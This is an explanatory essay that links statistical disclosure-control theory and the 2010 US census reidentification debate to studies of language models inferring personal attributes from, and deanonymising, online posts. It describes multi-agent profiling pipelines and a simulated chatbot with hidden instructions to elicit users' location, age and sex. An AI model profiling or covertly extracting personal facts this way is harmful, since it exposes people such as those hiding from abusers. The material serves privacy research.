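# Language models as reidentification engines and what disclosure-control research predicts

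## Disclosure control and how an identification attack is scored

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies and other data holders use to publish data without revealing facts about individuals. The methods guard mainly against reidentification, in which someone takes data stripped of names and works out whom they describe. For about fifty years the data were mostly census tables, survey files and health records. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have extended the problem to ordinary writing. A model can often infer where people live and what they do for a living from their forum comments, and it can sometimes match an account to a named person elsewhere online. Most of the vocabulary for describing such attacks comes from disclosure control, while the methods for scoring them come from computer science.

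### Where the field came from

A national statistical institute should publish figures detailed enough to be useful, but it has also promised respondents that nobody will learn their answers. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the European agencies' reference work, begins from this conflict. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, traces the field to public opposition to data collection from the 1960s onwards. Opposition was strong in the Netherlands, which held its last traditional census in 1971. In 1972 the statistician Ivan Fellegi wrote that keeping the public's trust was "literally a question of life or death" for the agencies.

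The US census statute, Title 13, forbids any publication from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or establishment. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) pointed out that a literal reading of this rule would stop most federal statistics, because any table reveals something, at least roughly, about everyone known to be in it. The committee wanted a workable definition and adopted one that Tore Dalenius, a Swedish statistician who advised it, had published in 1977. Under this definition, a release S discloses a fact D about a particular person if S lets someone determine D more accurately than they could without S.

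That definition is very broad, and the committee warned in the same chapter against requiring zero risk under it, because doing so would end a large proportion of the releases then being made. Agencies have followed that advice by setting a level of risk they can tolerate, then trying to keep as much useful detail as possible without exceeding it.

### Records, identifiers and what the attacker already knows

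Record-level data, or microdata, are files with one row per person, household or firm. Direct identifiers, such as a full name, email address or population registration number, identify a person by themselves. Quasi-identifiers, such as birth date, postcode or employer, can do so in combination. Many people share any one of these, but perhaps only one person has all three. In the *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control*, Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues (2009) add a third category, sensitive variables, which people would not want others to learn, and concede that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Religion, for example, can help identify someone and also be something they want to keep private. Prose contains many such items. A comment about living with a rare illness narrows down who wrote it and reveals their diagnosis.

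To reidentify someone from quasi-identifiers, an attacker also needs auxiliary information, which is anything they know or can look up beyond the released data, such as a voter list, a professional directory or gossip. Agencies therefore write down a disclosure scenario before they release a file. *Microdata*, a chapter of the European handbook, defines this as a set of realistic assumptions about what an intruder might know and could match against the file. In one standard scenario, the intruder is a nosy neighbour; in another, an honest researcher recognises the country's largest car maker without trying. An assessment of a release's safety is only as good as the scenario it assumes. Shlomo quotes a 1988 paper by Gerhard Paass, who suspected that against an intruder with extensive knowledge, only legal and organisational restrictions might reconcile privacy with good data. A program that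 can search the whole web has roughly that level of knowledge.

Three adjectives describe how far data stand from a name, and people often use them loosely.

Pseudonymous data or writing appears under a stable label other than the person's real name, such as an invented user name on a forum. Anyone can use the label to collect everything the account has posted, but the label alone does not reveal who the person is.

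*De-Identifying Government Datasets*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses "de-identification" for any process meant to remove the link between data and the person they describe. Calling data de-identified therefore does not guarantee that the link is gone.

"Anonymous" is the strongest of the three terms, since it means that nobody can tie the data to the person. The sources disagree on how to use these terms. For Elliot and colleagues, an "anonymised record" is one without direct identifiers, while data are "anonymous" only if the individual is not identifiable, so an anonymised record need not be anonymous. The *De-Identification Handbook*, a guide for health data, says absolute anonymity is often impractical because some possibility of reidentification usually remains. It also says that in 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, extended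 "pseudonymisation" to cover the treatment of quasi-identifiers as well as names.

### Three kinds of disclosure

The usual classification comes from a 1993 study by George Duncan and colleagues. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology adopted this classification for US agencies in *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*.

Identity disclosure occurs when someone links a record or text to a particular person. Suppose a hospital publishes a file without names, and one row describes a 41-year-old female vet in a village with only one vet. Her neighbours can find her row and read the rest of it.

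Attribute disclosure reveals a fact about a particular person, whether or not anyone finds that person's record. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gave an example in 1978. A table shows that 36 people in a state receive a benefit averaging $190 a month, and the programme's rules cap the payment at $190. The average can equal the maximum only if everyone receives the maximum, so anyone who knows that a neighbour is on the programme can work out the neighbour's payment. The table has no individual rows, and the auxiliary information is a public rule.

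Inferential disclosure happens when released data let someone guess a fact about a person much more accurately than they could before. If income closely follows home price in the released data, and home prices are public, a stranger can estimate a homeowner's income.

Agencies mostly choose not to guard against inferential disclosure, for which Hundepool and colleagues give two reasons. Users want statistics to infer how variables relate, so an agency that treated inference as disclosure could release nothing. Such inferences also predict the behaviour of groups, so they are poor guides to individuals. Unlike the first reason, which is a matter of principle, the second is an empirical claim about how accurate the guesses are, and it could stop being true.

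For record-level files, the European handbook focuses on identity disclosure, on the reasoning that an intruder who cannot find a person's row learns nothing private from it. An attacker who reads prose can work in the opposite order, first guessing a person's town and occupation from the text, then using those guesses as quasi-identifiers to find the person's name.

### The standard protections

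Agencies have five basic tools, which they often combine.

- Removing: the agency deletes direct identifiers, and sometimes single values that would make a record stand out.
- Coarsening: it swaps detail for broader categories, as when the US Census Bureau's public samples from the 1970 census identified no area with fewer than 250,000 people.
- Swapping: it pairs records that agree on chosen variables and exchanges other values between them, a technique that Dalenius and Steven Reiss first proposed in 1978, according to *Data Swapping*.
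- Adding noise: it changes values at random, as British statisticians did in small-area tables from the 1971 census by adding −1, 0 or +1 to each figure in the ratio 1:2:1.
- Restricting access: it leaves the detail in and controls who sees it, through licences, secure rooms, or systems that run a researcher's code and check the results before returning them.

Two later ideas quantify these protections. Under k-anonymity, at least k records share each combination of quasi-identifiers in the dataset. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output.

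All five tools assume a publisher who holds the data and can treat them before release. People posting on a forum have no such intermediary. They can still remove or coarsen details, for instance by leaving out their employer or writing "a city in the north", but they can hardly swap details without lying about themselves.

### Language models and search agents

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Engineers feed it an enormous quantity of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A user then gives it text, which may include long documents, and the model writes a reply piece by piece.

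Such a model can draw on two different sources of information about a person. One is trained-in knowledge, which it can recall without search or supplied documents. *Man vs the machine* (2023), an early experiment on names, isolates this source fairly well. The experimenters took 1,080 descriptions of 20 celebrities that an anonymisation tool had already processed, deleted the tool's placeholder tags, and asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series to name the person in each, a task an earlier study had given to human volunteers. The model had only the description and its training, so it could succeed only with people its training text covered well. Celebrities are the easiest case, because training text contains much less about most people. It also contains nothing published after the training ended.

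The other store is whatever the model can look up. A web-search agent is a language model that can use a search tool repeatedly. After reading each set of results, it decides whether to search again, read a page more closely, name a person, or give up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent full internet access and pseudonymous material from users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, an interview project run by the AI company Anthropic. The agent reidentified people in both groups with high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. This kind of attacker's auxiliary information is almost everything public that a search engine can find.

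### Precision, recall and abstention

Most of the results on language models depend on the exact meaning of "high precision." An invented example shows how the scoring works.

An attacker receives 100 pseudonymous accounts, each belonging to someone whose real name the experimenters know. For each account, the attacker may name a person or abstain. It names someone for 40 accounts and abstains on the other 60. Of the 40 names, 36 are right.

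Suppose an attacker has 100 targets, names 40 of them and gets 36 right. Precision is the share of the attacker's stated identifications that are correct, which is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of identifiable targets that the attacker correctly identifies, which is 36 out of 100, or 36%, if all the targets are identifiable. Abstentions lower recall but don't affect precision. If 20 of the targets had no match anywhere the attacker could look, recall would be 36 out of 80, or 45%.

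Neither number means much without the other, because an attacker can improve one at the expense of the other. Most attacks assign a confidence level to each guess and discard those below a threshold. The same invented attacker might score as follows at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Named | Correct | Abstained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% |
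| Middle | 40 | 36 | 60 | 90% | 36% |
| None | 100 | 52 | 0 | 52% | 52% |

With no threshold, the attacker correctly identifies the most people, but almost half of the names it gives are wrong, and someone holding the list could not tell which ones. Researchers therefore often fix the precision and compare recall. "Recall at 90% precision" is the largest share of targets that an attack can identify correctly while nine in ten of the names it gives are right. For the attacker in the table, it is 36%. Even at that precision, shown in the middle row, four accounts are matched to the wrong person, who may be blamed for what a stranger wrote.

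On this measure, Lermen and colleagues report up to 68% for methods built on language models, against near 0% for the best method without one, in tests with known answers. If every target had a match, 68% would mean that the attacker named someone for roughly 76 of every 100 accounts, got 68 right and 8 wrong, and named no one for the other 24. The method without a language model may well have made some correct guesses, but no threshold allowed it to name more than a few people and still be right nine times in ten.

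Agencies had a related measure long before, though they use it to forecast the results of an attack. Shlomo describes the version that Chris Skinner and others developed for survey files. For each record whose quasi-identifiers are unique in the file, F is the number of people in the whole population who share them. An intruder who picks one of those F people at random has a 1/F chance of being right, so the expected number of correct matches is the sum of 1/F over all such records. If a file has five unique records with F values of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, the sum is 1 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 3, and an intruder who names someone for all five should expect a precision of 60%.

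An intruder who also knew the population counts could do better by abstaining wherever F is above 1. That would leave two names, both correct if the data contain no errors, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. Without those counts, the intruder cannot tell which two of the five records have F = 1.

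## When a correct guess counts as a disclosure

Precision and recall count correct answers regardless of how the attacker reached them. But an attacker can be right about someone by luck, or because most people in the area are alike, without learning anything from the released data. Whether a correct guess counts as a disclosure depends on what the attacker would have guessed without that data.

Dalenius's definition of disclosure compares what can be learned about a person with and without a release. The resulting goal is for a release to reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. This is a strict standard because, in the wording that the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology printed, the person need not have taken part in the survey, and the fact disclosed need not be one the survey asked about. Under this definition, if a national diet survey helps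 a doctor make a better guess about the heart health of a man who never answered it, the survey has disclosed something about him.

### Why no useful release can meet the goal

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that the goal is impossible to achieve. In their example, a person's exact height is private, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark alone reveals little about her height, but the attacker can subtract two inches from the published average to get it exactly. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so leaving her out would not have protected her.

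Given four premises, the proof shows that for every useful release, some such remark exists, even if nobody makes remarks like that.

1. The release is useful: readers learn things from it that they could not have predicted.
2. The data almost always contain some fact whose exposure would be a breach of privacy.
3. The release alone does not expose that fact. If it did, it would already have failed.
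4. The attacker may hold any outside information, including a hint from someone who knows the data.

The proof uses the unpredictable part of the release as the key to a code. Suppose the secret is the digit 4 and the release contains a total whose last digit, 7, nobody could have predicted. Someone who knows both digits adds them, gets 11, and passes on only the final 1 as a hint. To a person with only the hint, all ten digits remain equally likely. A reader who also has the release can tell that the sum was 11 and subtract 7 to get 4. Dwork and Naor do the same with longer strings, and a second version of the proof covers noisy releases, where whoever writes the hint cannot know exactly which figures the reader will see.

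Dwork and Naor themselves call this attacker "arguably contrived" and warn against giving up on disclosure control because of it. Still, keeping the goal means dropping one of the premises, and each is hard to give up. An agency that drops usefulness might as well publish nothing. Dropping the fourth premise means assuming limits on what attackers know, as agencies do when they write disclosure scenarios, and those limits are harder to defend once a program can search the web.

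*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example, a 40-year-old smoker called Mr S. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude that his risk is high, and an insurer could charge him more for it. Researchers established the link before he was born, so his records were not in the data and he could not have prevented the harm by refusing to take part. By Dalenius's definition, those studies still disclosed something about Mr S. Bun and colleagues write that to accept this is "to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to comparing what people know before and after a release, because the comparison treats everything they learn from it as a violation,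 including general knowledge.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy changes the comparison. It asks how the release would have differed if one person's record had been missing. Dwork and Naor give the definition as follows. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

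Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

K is the whole process the agency uses to turn its data into a publication, including adding random noise, which is where the probabilities come from. The datasets can trade places in the formula, so the limit applies in both directions. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is. One person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so no record has any effect and the publication is worthless. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 148 at ε = 5, which is a weak guarantee.

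Randomised response, an old technique for asking embarrassing questions, is the easiest case to work through. A researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A cheat therefore says "yes" three times in four, and an honest taxpayer one time in four. Changing one person's true answer changes the chance of a "yes" from them by a factor of 3 at most, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. (The two datasets here differ in one person's answer instead of one person's presence, a common variant of the definition.)

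Suppose 300 of the 1,000 have cheated. The researcher can expect 225 "yes" answers from them and 175 from the other 700, which makes 400, or 40%. The researcher then subtracts the 25% of people who would say "yes" because of the coin alone and doubles the result to get 30%, which is correct. The method loses some accuracy, since the estimate will typically be off by about 27 people in either direction.

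Someone who knew the survey's result would put the chance that a particular respondent had cheated at 30%. After learning that the respondent said "yes", they would put it at 225 out of 400, or 56%. No single answer can more than triple the odds.

The survey's overall results also let outsiders guess with 30% confidence about residents who never took part, and differential privacy does not limit such guesses. It limits the increase from 30% to 56%, which depends on the person's own answer. It would also let researchers find that smoking causes cancer, and let them publish an average that reveals Terry Gross's height to within the noise added. Dwork and Naor accept that a bad disclosure can still happen, but not because of the person's own data.

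The protection also weakens for people whose data are correlated. If three members of a family all have the same answer, the factor for the family is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

### The 2010 census

The distinction between learning about a person and learning about people like them is central to a long argument over the US census. For the 2010 census, the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, most of them for census blocks, its smallest geographic areas, some of which had a single resident. The Bureau had swapped some households' records beforehand and considered that enough to make the tables safe. It considered the underlying records too risky to publish in full, so its public record-level files held only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

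Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. For one block with one resident, this takes a few minutes by hand. One table lists the resident's race as White, another lists a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together they make a record that the Bureau never published. For larger blocks, software looks for a set of records that reproduces every published count. From 34 sets of tables, the team reconstructed 308,745,538 records, one for each person counted, with block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

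These records had no names, so the team added them by matching block, sex and age against marketing files that anyone could have bought around 2010. The team then checked the race and ethnicity attached to each name against the confidential census answers. The attack produced matches for 166.1 million people, of which 68.5 million were correct, a precision of 41%. With a simulated attacker whose names, addresses and ages were as good as the census's own, 208.5 million of 267.8 million matches were correct, or 78%.

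An earlier version of the experiment, which the Bureau described in court in 2021, had confirmed matches for about 17% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never asked how many matches an attacker would get by guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic numbers of residents and found that a randomly drawn age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Because neighbours tend to share a race and ethnicity, assigning everyone the block's most common answer would be right 77.8% of the time. Combining the two gives a match rate of about 41%, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction. They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate rose with block size, as it would by chance, whereas a working reconstruction should show the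 opposite. They added that an intruder could not tell which of the inferences were true.

Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau conceded part of this. In their later experiment, assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity does slightly better overall than the reconstruction. But chance cannot explain the results for people who differ from their neighbours. In their example of a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" every time is right for the nine White residents and always wrong for the Asian resident. So they looked separately at people who did not share their block's most common race and ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age group there, and lived in a block where only one set of records fits the tables. The table shows the precision of each method using the marketing files.

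| Source of the guess | Everyone | People unlike their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| The block's most common answer | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| A random draw from the block's mix | 39.9% | 20.9% |

If these people had stayed out of the census, the tables could not have revealed their information, and the Bureau treats the gap in the right-hand column as evidence of disclosure. A guess can be confident without showing disclosure. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents reported being White in 2020, so a stranger can be nearly sure of any resident's race, whether or not that resident returned the form. Francis (2022), a critic of the Bureau, calls such guesses a "simple inference non-attack" in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, and the Bureau agrees that they don't show disclosure.

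Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that very many sets of records might fit the same tables, each assigning a different identity to the same row. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how far any two solutions could differ. If ages are grouped into the 38 bands that the block tables support, there is only one solution in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can check this from public data alone, which answers much of Ruggles and Van Riper's point that intruders cannot know when they are right. Some doubt remains because the reconstruction recovers the file after swapping, and a household in that file may have come from somewhere else.

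Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the headline totals, and the Bureau should have published a baseline from the start. But the Bureau has the stronger case that the tables exposed some people, though fewer than its early figures implied. Even with the simulated high-quality file, the exposed group is 3.4 million people, of whom the attack correctly labelled 2.3 million, a recall of 68%. The Bureau's critics also point out in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

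The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues ran the new system on the 2010 data and repeated the attack, precision for the exposed group fell to 21.7%, about the same as a random draw from the block's mix. Swapping half of all households would have left precision at 76.4%. Ruggles and Van Riper also objected that the new system adds error to every published count below the state level, and that objection still stands.

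On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any statistic, leaving it with fewer tools than it had in 2010. The order, as reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening the preferred protection and suppression a last resort. Dwork (2026) points out in *An American privacy emergency* that the ban also covers swapping, which the Bureau used from the 1990 census until differential privacy replaced it for 2020.

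Coarsening also fails against reconstruction. Dwork describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, where the agency publishes only totals that combine firms. Suppose the totals show 40 beer workers in North Bend, 35 in South Bend, 50 in brewing and 25 in bottling. Those four totals do not determine any firm's size. But if the agency also publishes that the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 45 people between them, then the North Bend brewery must have (40 + 45 − 25) ÷ 2 = 30 workers. An agency that does not add noise can prevent this only by publishing less. Bureau officials acknowledged in August that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

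### A post about the school holidays

The same test applies to ordinary writing. Suppose a pseudonymous member of a British baking forum posts on 24 June that the bairns finish school on Friday. "Bairn" means "child" in Scotland and north-east England. Most Scottish schools break up around the end of June, and most English ones break up several weeks later.

Invented rates can illustrate how much the post reveals. If a forum's 10,000 members are spread like the UK population, about 800 live in Scotland, so a reader who knows only the forum would put the chance that the poster lives there at 8%. If one in ten of the Scots and one in a hundred of the others would write "bairns", 80 Scots and 92 others remain, and the chance rises to 47%. If the holiday date also fits nine in ten of those Scots and one in fifty of those others, 72 Scots and about two others remain, and the chance rises to 98%.

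This is a disclosure under Dalenius's definition. It is also a disclosure under the stricter comparison with the same forum minus this person's post, because the guess then drops back to 8%. Common knowledge about dialect and school terms corresponds to the research on smoking, and the post corresponds to the news that Mr S smokes.

It is harder to say who made the disclosure. The writer published the clues, probably without noticing them. The forum displayed the post but, unlike a census office, never promised that nobody would draw conclusions from it. A person or a language model then put the clues together. Training the model with differential privacy would not have helped, because that limits what the model reveals about people in its training text, and the model saw this post only later, as input. Noise would have to be added to the post itself, as differentially private rewriting tries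 to do.

The size of the disclosure depends on what the attacker already knew. On a forum for Scottish hillwalkers, the starting probability might be 90%, and the same sentence would add little. The baseline should include the forum, the user name and any other information the attacker holds, and leave out only the text in question.

Some people would call all this ordinary reasoning, because the writer chose to post in public, any Scottish reader might have noticed, and nobody could enforce a rule against noticing. The argument of Bun and colleagues doesn't apply here, though it seems to support this view, because it covers conclusions that would hold without the person's data, and this one depends on that data.

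Others see a correct guess as a privacy harm. A woman hiding from a violent former partner is in the same danger whether he found her town in a leaked file or worked it out from her vocabulary. She also wrote for people who skim and didn't expect a program to comb through everything she had ever posted. Abowd and colleagues make a related point about the census. The method that reveals a person's race, which may seem harmless to some people, could also show that an older person lives alone or that a household has more people than its lease allows.

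People who hold either view can agree that the reader learned something from the post. They disagree about whether the reader was entitled to learn it, which depends on who the reader is and what they intend to do. The 1978 federal committee likewise left the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the person out of its definition of disclosure, and treated them as reasons to accept or refuse a risk.

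Disclosure-control research predicts that raw accuracy will be misleading for language models. Suppose a model names the right country for 90 of 100 commenters, and 85 of them are American. Answering "United States" every time scores 85, so the text seems to add five points. But if the model was right about 80 of the Americans and 10 of the other 15 people, it identified the country of ten people whom the constant answer always misses. Studies of how well models infer personal facts from text therefore need to compare accuracy with what an attacker could guess without the text, and calculate it separately for the people whom that guess gets wrong.

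## Inferring personal attributes from ordinary text

The table of benefit payments showed that attribute disclosure does not require an identifier. If the same is true of writing, a reader can learn where people live, how old they are or what they earn from comments that name nobody. Since 2023 researchers have tested this prediction by asking language models to guess such attributes from people's comments, then checking the guesses against what the researchers knew or believed about the writers.

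### From a remark to a fact

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first broad test of this kind. To avoid exposing anyone, they illustrate it with invented comments that closely resemble real ones. In one, a commuter complains about an intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, which drivers in Melbourne use to keep clear of the trams. OpenAI's GPT-4 used knowledge from its training to connect the hook turn to Melbourne, and gave the hook turn as the reason for its answer.

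Other examples take more steps. One writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing as their only memory from first grade. First-graders are about six, so the writer was born around 1963 and would have been about 60 in 2023. Another commutes near Stanley Park on a "1 zone faresaver". The FareSaver was a Vancouver ticket, which rules out the Stanley Park in Liverpool. A student explains that "RS" was obligatory before university in Switzerland. RS is the Swiss army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is male.

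A model usually infers income from several cues rather than a single word. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) lists part-time work, rent pressure and repeated budgeting habits as typical cues. Each is weak, but a model can combine them across hundreds of posts. People usually reveal their relationship status in passing, by mentioning a wife or an ex.

An attacker who runs a chatbot can also ask users questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out where its users lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were 20 invented people instructed not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time.

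### The 2023 test on real Reddit users

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues took 520 random public profiles from Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums. The profiles contained 5,814 comments, written from 2012 to early 2016 in 381 forums that the team thought likely to contain personal details, such as forums for particular cities. They called the dataset PersonalReddit and did not publish it.

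The true answers were unknown, so two members of the team read every profile and wrote down what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also recorded how certain they were of each label. They could see which forum a comment came from, which the models could not, and could search the web for the hardest cases.

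The team then scored nine models on the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. An exact age counted as correct if it was within five years. The two readers had spent 112 hours labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

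Those percentages cover only facts that a human reader had already found. With 520 people and eight attributes there were 4,160 facts, and the readers labelled 1,184 of them, or 28%. GPT-4's first guesses matched about 911 labels, fewer than two per person. The scoring ignored any guesses the model might have made about the rest. The 85.5% is therefore closer to recall than to precision. It measures how many of the findable facts the model found, not how often the model would be wrong if it guessed all eight attributes for everyone.

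The models might also have seen these old comments in training. The team tested for this by giving models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and comparing their continuations with the real ones. The few close matches were web addresses, well-known jokes and other widely copied text. The team could not run this check on Anthropic's Claude models, but for GPT-4 the results make memorisation an unlikely explanation.

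### SynthPAI, a dataset of invented people

Because PersonalReddit describes real people, other researchers could not use it. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). GPT-4 generated 300 fictional people, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes. Language-model agents then played these people in 103 simulated discussion threads, producing 7,823 comments. The agents were instructed to let the profile show strongly in their comments without stating the facts outright. Forty volunteers who tried to tell the synthetic comments from real Reddit ones were right 51.9% of the time, close to chance.

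GPT-4's first guess was right for 76% of the SynthPAI labels, about ten points below its score on PersonalReddit. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Reddit users stating their age or city directly, which the synthetic writers had to avoid.

Because the profiles came first, the true answers are known, and human labels can be checked against them. The labels that people assigned to SynthPAI matched the underlying profile 83% of the time. The team then removed the wrong labels, leaving 1,110. As with PersonalReddit, the final test contains only facts that a careful reader could work out.

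One weakness of SynthPAI is that its comments may reveal more about their supposed writers than real comments would. A model asked to write as a nurse from Naples will draw on whatever it associates with nurses and Naples, and a second model can pick up the same associations when it reads the comments. Volunteers' failure to spot the synthetic comments does not rule this out, because a comment can sound human and still be unusually typical of its supposed writer.

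### Newer models and teams of agents

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four agents that infers personal attributes from an account's posts. One agent plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal facts and rates its confidence in each, and one merges the results and resolves contradictions. Running on GPT-4, the system takes about 30 seconds and costs 59 cents per account, while a person needs roughly an hour.

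Unlike the 85% in the Reddit study, the reported accuracy of 85 to 92% is the share of the 100 most-followed individual Twitter accounts that GPT-4 correctly named. The team masked names, places and organisations in the tweets, AutoProfiler built a profile from what remained, and GPT-4 tried to name the celebrity from the profile. The accuracy depended on which of five models ran AutoProfiler. With GPT-5 it was 95%, though GPT-5 may have seen the tweets in training. Because the accounts belong to celebrities, these figures are weak evidence of how accurately the method could identify anyone else. The accuracy of the individual facts is more informative. It ranged from 83 to 91% for 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students, whose details the team checked against their homepages and professional profiles.

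The table shows the accuracy of the first guess for each attribute. The first column comes from Staab and colleagues, the second from Yukhymenko and colleagues, and the last two from Du and colleagues.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
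| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

In the table, the agents improve GPT-5's score on every attribute, by as much as 19 points for occupation. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and found no gain. A single plain request scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. Their scoring accepted a correct but vaguer place and an age range that contained the true age, which may explain why the plain request did so well. They also tested real Reddit users who display their age and sex beside their user names. AutoProfiler failed to finish for about three users in ten, mostly those with the longest histories. Among the 143 users for whom every method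 produced an answer, the plain request was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. It is therefore doubtful that four agents profile people better than one model with a long enough memory.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how well a language model could infer personal attributes from 240 synthetic chatbot conversations with known profiles. The model found an average of nine attributes per conversation. It was right on the first guess for 76.5% of the 2,166 attributes and within three guesses for 94.3%. First guesses were correct more often for basic facts such as age and marital status (80.4%) than for facts about mental health (74.6%).

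In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 67% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about where users lived earned a high score, as did 45% of its inferences about their families. These percentages are rough because each seems to be based on only a dozen or so cases (45.45% is 5 out of 11). The scores in both studies are lower than GPT-4's on Reddit in 2023, but the texts and attributes differ, so this does not show that models have become worse.

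### How much of the accuracy holds up

In every study so far, the models may be less accurate than their scores indicate. The PersonalReddit labels are guesses that people made from the same comments the models read. When both labellers read the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, but they could both be wrong, and the SynthPAI check suggests that people often are.

Models are still accurate when the true answers are known. Staab and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on a dataset of 1,900 Twitter users from a 2018 competition, labelled with each user's sex. It was right for 90.2% of them, compared with 82.2% for the best specialised system in the competition. The dataset had equal numbers of men and women, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Khan and colleagues found a similar result among Reddit users who had declared their own attributes, with 92% accuracy for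 a plain request, even though the team had removed comments that stated age or sex directly. The objection to guessed labels therefore fails for sex and is weaker for age. For income, none of these studies has true labels for real people.

The headline figures for PersonalReddit do not subtract what an attacker could guess without the text. This is a bigger problem than the uneven number of labels per attribute. Sex, which is easy to guess, supplies about a quarter of the labels, but weighting all eight attributes equally lowers GPT-4's score only from 85.5% to 81%. The missing baseline matters little for location, because no single city is the right answer for most Reddit users.

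The age and income results are more open to the objection that a constant guess could also score well. With a five-year margin, always guessing 25 is right for everyone from 20 to 30, which probably covers a large share of Reddit. Income had only 40 labels, sorted into five bands, and GPT-4 got 25 of them right. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%, and a constant guess might reach the lower end of that range. The studies also don't report accuracy separately for the people a constant guess would get wrong, the comparison that made the census evidence convincing.

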